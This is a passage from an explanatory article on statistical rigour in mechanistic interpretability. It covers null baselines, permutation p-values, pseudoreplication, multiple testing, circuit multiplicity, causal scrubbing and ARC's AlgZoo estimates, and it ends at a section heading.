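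Some of those failures could have occurred because the causal test was too insensitive to detect real effects. A positive control checks for this by applying the test to a case where the effect is known to exist. Liao and Cao included one in their pendulum study by adding a readout that really depended on energy.

Rejecting a null also supports only the claim that the null was designed to test. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads that tended to be active together. In OLMoE, a model with many alternative subnetworks, the grouping was 3.05 standard deviations better than the average from randomly divided data. But removing the resulting group of heads improved the model's predictions. The comparison with random data showed that the grouping was unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not test whether the heads help the model.

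### A study of recurrent policies

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined activity substitution with a form of knockout and a null baseline. They trained recurrent networks as policies, which choose an agent's next action from what it observes. In one task, the agent has to cross a 10 × 10 maze while seeing only a 3 × 3 window around itself. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it has learned about the maze.

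After a few attempts, the agent repeats the same route and its hidden state traces a closed loop. Small disturbances shrank in trained networks and grew in untrained ones. But the observations also repeat, and that alone could push the hidden state into a loop. To test this, Li and colleagues started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and replayed the observations from one route for 1,000 steps. Many runs settled into stable loops, but most of these loops gave the wrong actions and so could not have kept the agent on its route, while only a few tight clusters gave the right ones.

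They then tested whether similar routes have similar loops. They represented each route as a map whose values fade with distance from the path, and each loop as its average hidden state. They compared the two using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each set of data, along which the two sets correlate most strongly. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten pairs.

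As a null baseline, they made 10,000 artificial loops. At each step they drew a random hidden state and adjusted it so that the network's output layer would choose the same action as the trained agent. This kept the actions and the number of units but removed the learned dynamics. The correlations dropped sharply after the first three pairs, so producing the right actions doesn't explain the correlations in all ten pairs.

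This null is weaker than it looks because each artificial state is unrelated to the previous one and to what the agent sees. The average state over a loop can reflect little more than how often the agent makes each of the four possible moves. Those four proportions must add up to 1, so only three are independent, which probably explains why three correlations survived. An untrained recurrent network given the real observations would be a harder test because its hidden state would also reflect where the agent had been.

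The correlations could not show whether the agent used these directions, so Li and colleagues ran an injection test in the maze. They took the hidden state of an agent that had settled on its best route and gave all or part of it to an agent at the start of an episode. They then counted the steps until the agent settled on the best route:

| Starting hidden state | Most common search time |
|---|---|
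| Empty, as usual | about 250 steps |
| The complete settled state | about 50 steps |
| Main CCA dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| Main CCA dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The main CCA dimensions were therefore enough to give the advantage, and the advantage disappeared without them. General damage probably does not explain this loss, because randomising all the other dimensions did no visible harm, and randomising the main ones only returned the agent to its usual search time. However, the two sets differ in size, so they are not exactly matched controls.

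The 10,000 artificial loops served as a null for the correlations but not for this injection test. The test also lacks an important control, which is to inject a settled state from a different maze. That control could show whether some of the advantage comes from a general change, such as exploring less, that would help in any maze. A general change is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because an agent that only explored less would still lack information about the route.

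## What thousands of trials can and cannot show

Once a researcher has chosen a null and run it many times, the test comes down to ranking the real effect among the control effects. If k of N control effects are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

If the null is true, the real intervention is one more draw from the same pool as the controls. Its effect is then equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 effects, so the chance that it comes in the top k + 1 is (k + 1)/(N + 1). The formula adds one to N because the real effect belongs in the pool, and one to k because the real effect is at least as large as itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that this amounts to counting the original, unshuffled data as one of the shuffles.

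With N random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so the p of 0.001 in the audit of attention heads was the lowest that 1,000 random sets could give.

Many programs calculate k/N instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, for example, k/N makes both k = 0 and k = 1 significant. If the null is true, one of these comes up 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. In their genetics example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each gives about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and these remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

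With a single control, p cannot be below 1/2, and the control may be unusual. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) knocked out one random set of heads in Pythia 1B, matched by layer to the heads under test, and got 36.05%. Eight more random sets averaged 8%.

### When the controls run out

In a network of 16 units, a researcher who compares one unit's knockout with knockouts of the others has only 15 controls. Even if that unit has the largest effect, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. Running 100,000 inputs would measure each effect more precisely, but there would still be only 16 effects to rank. Drawing 10,000 random control units doesn't help, because the draws repeat the same 15 units. Treating these draws as separate controls would give a p-value of about 0.0001, even though a unit picked at random has the largest effect one time in 16.

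Groups of units allow smaller p-values. Sixteen units form 560 sets of three, so the p-value for a set the researcher named in advance could be as low as 1/560, or about 0.002. Random directions and shuffled donors are practically unlimited, but they rule out different alternative explanations. The p-value also depends only on rank, so a unit whose knockout does fifty times as much damage as any other still gets 0.0625. Most people would rightly find that result more convincing than a typical result with the same p-value.

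The same limit affects a much larger simulation. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) simulated the whole nervous systems of two adult fruit flies, a female and a male, from published wiring diagrams. Each simulation had about 160,000 neurons and controlled a simulated body. To find out which behaviours depended on the exact wiring, Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections in several ways, usually making five networks of each kind. A behaviour counted as dependent on the wiring if the real network's result fell outside the range of results from all the shuffled networks.

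With five shuffled networks, the real one will be the highest or lowest of the six by chance a third of the time. With ten, this happens about 18% of the time, and reducing the chance to 5% takes 39 shuffled networks. Muñoz Arias therefore treats a single result of this kind as an indication, and looks for agreement across kinds of shuffle, measures and flies.

A result from the female fly supports this caution. In response to sugar, the motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fired 20.1 times per second. In five networks with connections shuffled among neurons of the same type, it fired 24 to 45 times per second. The real rate was below that range, but the neuron clearly still responded after the shuffle, and in the male the real rate was inside the range. Muñoz Arias concludes that feeding does not depend on the exact partners within a cell type.

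The evidence is better for a reflex that resists a push on a leg joint. In the male, the joint moved 0.29 to 0.51 times as far with the motors on as with them off. In the shuffled networks, ten of each of two kinds, the ratio was 0.60 to 1.01. The real network had a 2/11 chance of falling outside the range of each kind by luck, but these chances can't be multiplied to give 3%, because both comparisons use the same real network. If it happens to be unusual, it will probably fall outside both ranges. If the two kinds of shuffled network behaved alike, the chance of falling outside the range of all 20 would be 2/21, nearly 10%. The reflex also fell outside the range of all 20 shuffled networks in the female, which is more persuasive.

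### What counts as one observation

Repeating the same run a thousand times on a network with no internal randomness gives only one observation. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that chance enters only through the inputs and interventions the researcher samples. An average effect is always taken over some population of inputs and interventions, and changing that population changes the claim. For example, swapping each part of a network's state with probability 0.1 tests an explanation under mild disturbance, and raising the probability to 0.5 tests it under severe disturbance.

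In a small network, the researcher may not need to sample. There are only 1,024 bit sequences of length ten, and running all of them gives the exact average effect on those sequences. The result may not extend to longer sequences or other networks.

When the researcher does sample, the number of runs can be far larger than the number of independent observations. For n independent observations with a standard deviation of s, the standard error (the typical error of their average) is s/√n. A sample of 100 inputs makes 9,900 ordered pairs of base and donor, but each input appears in 198 of them. Suppose the effect of a swap is the sum of one amount that depends on the base and an unrelated amount that depends on the donor. The average over all 9,900 pairs is then no more certain than an average over 100 independent pairs, and using n = 9,900 would make the standard error about ten times too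 small. The researcher can instead estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the inputs and rebuilding the pairs from each new sample.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and claims a million observations, but has only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The time steps of a single recurrent run are not independent observations either. Krishnamachari usually advises reducing each independent run to one number and comparing those numbers.

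### One network or many

For a claim about how a type of network solves a task, each trained network is one observation. In the parity study by He and colleagues, all 30 networks had perfect accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units whose swap made the network give the donor's parity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Someone who trained only one of the networks that needed three units could confirm that number with a million swaps, but would be wrong about eleven of the other 29 if they assumed it applied to all of them.

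The same thing happens in language models. At the same threshold, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads for the two-name task, while five models with its architecture, trained from different random starting points, needed two each.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, separates the variation that comes from training seeds, from maps and from repeated evaluation. A training seed is the number that sets the random starting weights and other random choices in training. With just two sources of variation, networks and trials, the variance of the overall average is

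σ²(networks) / (number of networks) + σ²(trials) / (total number of trials).

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1. With 5,000 trials on one network, the standard error is 0.1, almost all of it due to differences between networks. Spreading the same 5,000 trials over 50 networks reduces it to 0.014. Small networks train quickly, so training more of them is often the best use of extra computing time.

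Agreement among a few networks is weak evidence that a finding holds generally. The base-digit study used three networks. If a finding holds in all three, it could still fail in up to 63% of networks trained the same way, at 95% confidence. If it holds in 30 out of 30, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

The networks must also be independent. The recurrent-network study *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026) repeated its experiments on 20 new training seeds. Its original seed formula could produce overlapping values, so supposedly separate parts of the experiment might reuse the same random numbers. The replication replaced that formula. It ran 1,000 trajectories per model on one task, but still counted only the 20 training units as independent samples.

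More interventions on each network can reveal more about that network. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built artificial networks of 24 components with known roles, such as redundant pairs. A separate model learned to predict the damage from knocking out pairs that it had not yet seen knocked out. Its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 when it could learn from 56 pair knockouts instead of 4. Tomaszewski still based the statistical tests on the 30 seeds, not on the thousands of knockouts.

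### Significance and size

Suppose an intervention changes the margin by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 over 5,000 independent trials. The standard error is 0.1/√5000, or 0.0014, so the change is 3.5 standard errors from zero and p is about 0.0004. In the three-unit network, where the margin is 1.5, a change of 0.005 would not alter any answers.

With enough trials, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including a slight mismatch between the real intervention and its control. A tiny p-value may therefore show only that the control units were a little less active than the unit under test. Reporting the change with its uncertainty, as in 0.005 ± 0.003, makes its size clear.

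But a small average can also come from a few large effects. If the intervention lowers the margin by 2 in one trial out of 400 and does nothing in the rest, the average change is again 0.005, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 and the same p-value. About 12 of the 5,000 answers would then flip. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs to look at the individual trials.

Effects often vary a lot between inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found so much variation in exact, single-input effects that they describe a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property. With this much variation, small changes in the data led to very different circuits.

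### Testing many units

If a researcher tests 16 units at a threshold of 0.05 each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, assuming that none of the units matters and the tests are independent.

Holm's method keeps the chance of at least one false positive among the 16 tests at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With N controls per unit, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so meeting the first threshold of 0.003125 requires at least 319 controls. With 99 controls, p cannot fall below 0.01, so no unit could pass, however much damage its removal did.

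Before seeing the results, the researcher also has to decide which tests belong together. Tomaszewski grouped the main hypotheses of each experiment in advance and did not let a good secondary result make up for a failed main one. In the first experiment, three of the four main hypotheses passed. The fourth, that the method would recover pairs of components that work only together, failed, and the paper reports it as a failure.

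Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good also causes more false alarms. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a set of intervals wide enough to be valid at every stopping point. The simplest version needs more trials because its intervals are wider. For a score between 0 and 1, a guaranteed 95% interval after 1,000 trials is ±0.043 if the researcher fixed that number beforehand, but ±0.095 if they could stop at any time. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the observed variance reached its conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer trials than the simplest one.

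Picking the unit with the largest measured effect creates a similar problem. Suppose none of the 16 units has any effect, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.01. The largest measured effect will average about 0.018. Testing that unit again on the same inputs repeats the same chance error. On new inputs its effect will average zero, which is why the attention-head audit used different examples to choose its heads and to test them. Repeating the selection is also informative, since Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that circuits can change when researchers select them on a new batch of prompts from the same source.

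Jiang points out that a probe is often near-perfect at several layers, so the choice of "best" layer is arbitrary and depends on how the software breaks ties. If the researcher then removes the probe's direction at that layer, the measured damage also depends on the tie-break.

Trials on new inputs test the selected unit in the same network. Testing a general claim requires new networks, but unit 5 in one network need not correspond to unit 5 in another. The researcher must therefore fix the rule for choosing the unit in advance and apply it separately to each network. *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026) followed this pattern in one experiment, choosing its settings on two pilot seeds and testing them on eight others.

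### Choices that more trials cannot average out

Two researchers can get all of this right and still reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens for circuits in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the value that replaces removed activity, the measure of success and the rule that sets the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contribute most and how large the circuit is.

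Two different combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement, 41.1% of the total, a large circuit mainly in the early layers was responsible. In the next most common, 28.5% of the total, it was a small circuit mainly in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, hardly more than their accuracies alone would produce.

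Fixing the measure of success reduced the disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Larger samples of prompts would therefore have barely reduced the disagreement between analysts. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistical practice addresses, from other problems, such as measuring something different from what the claim is about.

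Mahale's null baseline was misleading at first. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 67.7% of the time, less often than the real ones, which made the real circuits look less stable. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and MLP block, so it always leads to the same statement. When Mahale used circuits of equal size and compared only the layers credited, the real ones disagreed 27.1% of the time and the random ones 38.2%, so real circuits are more stable than random ones, but still not very stable.

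The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations dropped out because no circuit met the size rule. The losses were uneven, so one measure of success accounts for 52% of the remaining combinations instead of the planned 25%. The exact percentages therefore depend on the mix of measures that remained. Mahale calculates no p-values across combinations because the combinations are a designed grid, not a random sample.

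The same exercise is easy in a small network. Two replacement values, two measures of damage and two ways of timing the intervention make eight combinations. A researcher can run them all and report how many lead to the same conclusion.

### Predicting what new networks will do

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure, called Predict-Intervene-Validate, that combines several of these safeguards. First, the researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it, and tests it blind on models not used to develop it. Next, the researcher runs interventions at several strengths, with controls. Finally, the researcher checks whether the claim still holds in a new setting without readjusting anything.

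Bugaud tried this on simple recurrent networks, to test a claim about hidden-state dimensions that do not vary with the input. The blind test used 300 new networks. Given one network with the predicted property and one without, the registered score ranked them correctly 97% of the time. At the chosen cut-off, 97.8% of its positive predictions were right, and it found 92.0% of the positive cases. Altering the weights broke the proposed mechanism in all 393 cases. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

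Bugaud reports p-values below 10⁻⁴² for the alterations and below 10⁻⁷¹ for the larger scale. Values this small add little, because any remaining doubt is about whether the controls are sound or the cases independent, and the p-value calculation assumes both. It is more reassuring that 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds, because this shows the procedure can reject ideas that a researcher thought worth testing.

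## Whether the interventions identify one mechanism

An effect can exceed every null baseline and recur in new networks, yet still fit more than one account of how the network works. Showing that a unit carries a particular variable takes more evidence than showing that it affects the output, and showing that the network runs a particular algorithm takes more still.

### From an effect to an algorithm

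If changing a unit changes the output, the unit affects the output, but this reveals little about what information the unit carries. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons with large effects. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect also carried over to ten new questions.

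But giving the neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed nothing. Those values were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing the neurons had mostly removed a constant, like the offset of 5 in the earlier knockout example. The neurons affect the answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information specific to the question.

To show that units carry a variable, the researcher has to choose the variable and then test it with the matched donors described earlier. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that this choice is subjective and comes before any causal inference.

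A network can compute running parity by storing one bit and flipping it whenever a one arrives, or by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. Suppose a group of units stores the count. Replacing a count of 2 with 3 reverses the answer, but replacing a count of 1 with 3 does not. The units therefore pass every test for carrying the parity, even though they store the full count and the network doesn't use the bit-flipping algorithm.

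To claim that a network runs an algorithm, the researcher has to locate each intermediate variable, predict the effects of swapping them separately and together, and show that rival algorithms would produce different effects. Joshi and colleagues point out that a unique answer requires knowing which changes produce the same measurements. Swapping parity values can't show whether the network keeps a count or flips a bit. Testing longer sequences might, because a counter can run out of range. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a related problem, in which an algorithm counts as a valid account of a system on one set of inputs but predicts the wrong output for an input outside that set.

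### Parity in six units

He and colleagues tested which units carry the parity in 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units. In each test, a network separately read a three-bit base sequence and a three-bit donor sequence. The researchers replaced some of the units' values from the base sequence with those from the donor sequence, then let the network read three more bits. The swap succeeded if the network output the parity of the donor's bits and the three new bits combined.

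Each of the three parts can be any of eight three-bit strings, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 contexts. Six units form 64 sets, so intervening on every set in every context takes 512 × 64 = 32,768 interventions and leaves no sampling error.

Swapping no units succeeds about half the time, because half of the base and donor pairs have the same parity. A 90% success rate therefore means that the swap reverses the answer in 80% of opposite-parity pairs, assuming it never makes a same-parity pair fail. The equally accurate networks needed two, three or four units swapped to reach this threshold.

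The size of the smallest set depends heavily on the success-rate threshold. In one network, the best three-unit set rose above the 90% threshold between two points in training, so the smallest set shrank from four units to three while accuracy stayed at 100%. A difference of one unit can therefore reflect a very small difference in success rate.

The paper's title says that the networks have different mechanisms, but the swaps show only that the networks spread the parity over different numbers of units. Two networks could differ in this way and still run the same algorithm. Even if both needed three units, their algorithms could be different.

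### What a verdict costs

He and colleagues also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism when nobody can run every case. They consider rules that assert a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. The number needed depends on the information distance, D*, which is the average evidence per trial, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false.

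They prove that any rule that is sure to eventually establish the claim needs at least log(1/α) / D* trials on average. As α approaches zero, an adaptive experiment can reach this minimum even if the mechanism is not known in advance.

If D* is zero, no number of trials can tell two systems apart. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain with exactly the same relationship between input and output at a chosen delay, so a researcher who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can never distinguish them. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

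For the parity networks, a typical claim is that some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time. If the best such set succeeds at a rate μ and the threshold is τ, then

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 180 |
| 0.91 | 5,200 |
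| 0.901 | 540,000 |

When the best set is close to the threshold, a gap ten times smaller means the claim takes about a hundred times as much testing to prove. A near-tie between two sets that both clear the threshold comfortably adds little testing, because either one proves the claim. The tests by He and colleagues needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

The wording of a claim also affects how much testing it needs. One successful example is enough to show that some small set works, but showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set. In language models, ruling out every individual attention head took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

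The usual shortcut is to test every candidate on the same batch of prompts and report the best score. With 100 prompts, this accepted 38% of the claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, it still accepted 16% of them, because the best score among many candidates is often partly due to luck.

He and colleagues then registered claims and predicted costs for seven larger language models before testing them. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. For recalling capital cities, the smallest sufficient set was two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three versions were at least 99.9% accurate. These are strong results about which components are enough to transfer an answer, but they don't show what those components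 compute.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations pass the field's tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, the parity of two bits. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic. For example, a network could check that at least one bit is on and that they are not both on. It could also check whether only the first bit is on and whether only the second is on, then output 1 if either is true.

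They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly after everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activity. They found 45,543 consistent labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. At most one of the two algorithms can fully describe the network's computation, but the swaps they tested could not rule out either.

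Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two to five units, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

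Some of the 85 circuits may be near-duplicates, because a circuit could qualify even if it was just a smaller qualifying circuit plus a spare connection. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because Méloux and colleagues removed redundant ones and the matches had to hold under interventions as well as fit ordinary activity.

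However, different circuits do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were and ran the search three times for each condition. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and so did circuits from repeated searches under the same condition.

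Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other conditions. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activity between rare and common words also worked.

As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules and used knockouts to confirm that the transformers relied on different components for each rule. The same procedure detected that difference, though it might miss finer specialisation, such as individual features inside a component. But the results suggest that a search often picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and that counting circuits can greatly overstate the number of mechanisms.

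### Separate groups that change the same answer

Knocking out or swapping whole groups of neurons raises the same problem in larger models. Yavuz describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, which changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers. This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needed all 18 or whether other neurons could have done the same.

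Yavuz investigated this with different neurons in three smaller models. Each question required two steps. In one example, the model had to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This made the model favor the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

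Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less confident. It happened in 13 of 15 cases with an original margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

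This pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add. Suppose swapping any one of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, swapping any four neurons changes the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that can each change it. If the margin starts at 6.5, changing the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap in a group of 12. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and only the starting margin differs. A scaled version of this additive model fits Yavuz's data fairly well, so separate sufficient subsets are weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

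It is also somewhat unclear what the neurons carry. Substituting values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect seems to come from disrupting the original answer. Yavuz does not claim that the neurons hold only the intermediate answer.

The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* shows how further tests can break such ties, using a toy network small enough to examine every subcircuit. It compares a clean run with a corrupted run and moves activity between them in four ways:

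| Score | Intervention | Result if the subcircuit is a good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Put the subcircuit's clean activity into the corrupted run | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Put the subcircuit's corrupted activity into the clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Put clean activity from everything else into the corrupted run | The clean output does not return |
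| Independence | Put corrupted activity from everything else into the clean run | The clean output survives |

Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several did on necessity. Only one had the highest scores on both completeness and independence, so the interventions outside the subcircuit distinguished the candidates. But that subcircuit was defined only as a set of units, and the top-scoring ways of connecting those units were tied.

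### Testing a whole explanation

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing in 2022. It starts from a written hypothesis about what each part of the network computes. The hypothesis implies that many changes to the network's activity should not affect its performance, and causal scrubbing makes those changes all at once. It replaces the activity of parts the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activity from random inputs. For each relevant part, it uses activity from an input that has the same value of the variable the part is thought to compute. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

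Suppose the hypothesis is that only a carries x to the answer in the three-unit network, where y = a + 0.5b + 0c. Causal scrubbing then replaces b and c with their values on random inputs. For x = +1, the output becomes 1.5 or 0.5, so every answer is still correct, but the average margin falls from 1.5 to 1. The drop shows that b also contributes, which the hypothesis left out.

Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of units stores the parity, but the group stores the count. The test will replace a count of 1 with a count of 3, since both are odd, and the answer won't change. Vague hypotheses also pass easily, such as the claim that a recurrent network's whole hidden state determines its answer.

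*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turned similar ideals into statistical tests in 2024 and applied them to six published circuits. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to each outscore the other about half the time. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining model is unrelated to that of the full model. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections from a random path added to the circuit.

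| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Copying repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Two-name task | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The tests are strict, and the circuits that failed were still much better than random parts of the model. But a pass means only that the test found no significant violation, which is more likely with fewer examples. None of the three tests checks whether a different circuit would pass just as well.

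### Predicting accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets a different standard. It treats an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of the network's loss, derived from its structure instead of from running examples. A good explanation should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the advantage of using structure with an output that requires three independent conditions. If each condition has about a one-in-a-million probability, estimating the output's probability by sampling takes roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

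ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing this standard. The networks ARC has studied most are recurrent, and their task is to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the worked examples, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related to the loss.

The simplest network has two hidden units, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. It chooses between the positions by the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which region the inputs fall in. ARC showed that the sign is always right in four of the six regions. In the other two, it is always right only if the coefficients are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2¹¹. The network is therefore wrong in a thin wedge of inputs, and its error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured rate,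 and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC also checks whether an explanation relies on too many unexplained coincidences, a method it calls surprise accounting. Here, checking the signs and sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits of surprise, comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4, and finding them nearly equal in the other two adds about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so ARC considers the network fully understood. In a deeper network, the number of regions grows exponentially, so a region-by-region explanation would need far too many bits.

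The next network has four hidden units, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its method was about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but not the one with 16 hidden units, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%.

ARC did work out several neurons in the 432-parameter network. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 approximately follow

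h₂(t+1) = h₂(t) + h₄(t), h₄(t+1) = max(0, x(t) − h₂(t) − h₄(t)).

With inputs of 1, 3 and 2, the pair (h₂, h₄) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). The two values always add up to the largest input so far. Neurons 6 and 1 use this to track the maximum with one recent input left out. ARC extended the idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which reaches 99% accuracy.

However, most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade network. The approximation errors also build up. ARC therefore has a readable account of five neurons but no estimate that explains why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

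A reader commenting on *AlgZoo* found that almost every knockout greatly reduced accuracy, so nearly all 16 neurons are necessary, which does little to narrow down the algorithm. The same reader later showed that the network's steps combine into a single linear map once the pattern of active neurons is known. Nobody in the discussion used these findings to estimate accuracy, and the challenge appears to be still open as of December 2026.

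ARC has since tried an easier version of the problem in a contest organised with AIcrowd, where entrants must predict the average activity of neurons in networks with random weights better than sampling does. ARC reports that its own methods beat sampling on wide networks but fail as the networks get deeper. AIcrowd calls the problem "remarkably hard" for trained networks.

### Stating the assumptions

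Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. For a substitution, these might include that the swap activates no dormant pathway and that the chosen units account for every route by which the variable reaches the output. A large effect does not test either assumption, which is why Lin and Liu distinguish validation from identification.

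They had two people assess 30 papers. None had a dedicated section on such assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a measure such as an ablation effect as causal support without stating the assumptions. The exact number depends on how one resolves the assessors' disagreements.

The figure of zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the assessors read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where a section on assumptions would rarely show up. A separate audit of ten papers, which used evidence from the main text, also found no dedicated section, but six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions at least partly. One person assessed those ten papers, and Lin and Liu had chosen them deliberately, so neither audit shows how common the problem is across the field.

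Lin and Liu's proposed remedy is still sensible. They want authors to say whether they are making a causal claim, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In the six-unit study, for example, one assumption would be that swaps after three bits are representative of swaps later in a longer sequence. Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that such lists could become boilerplate.

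### Using an incomplete explanation

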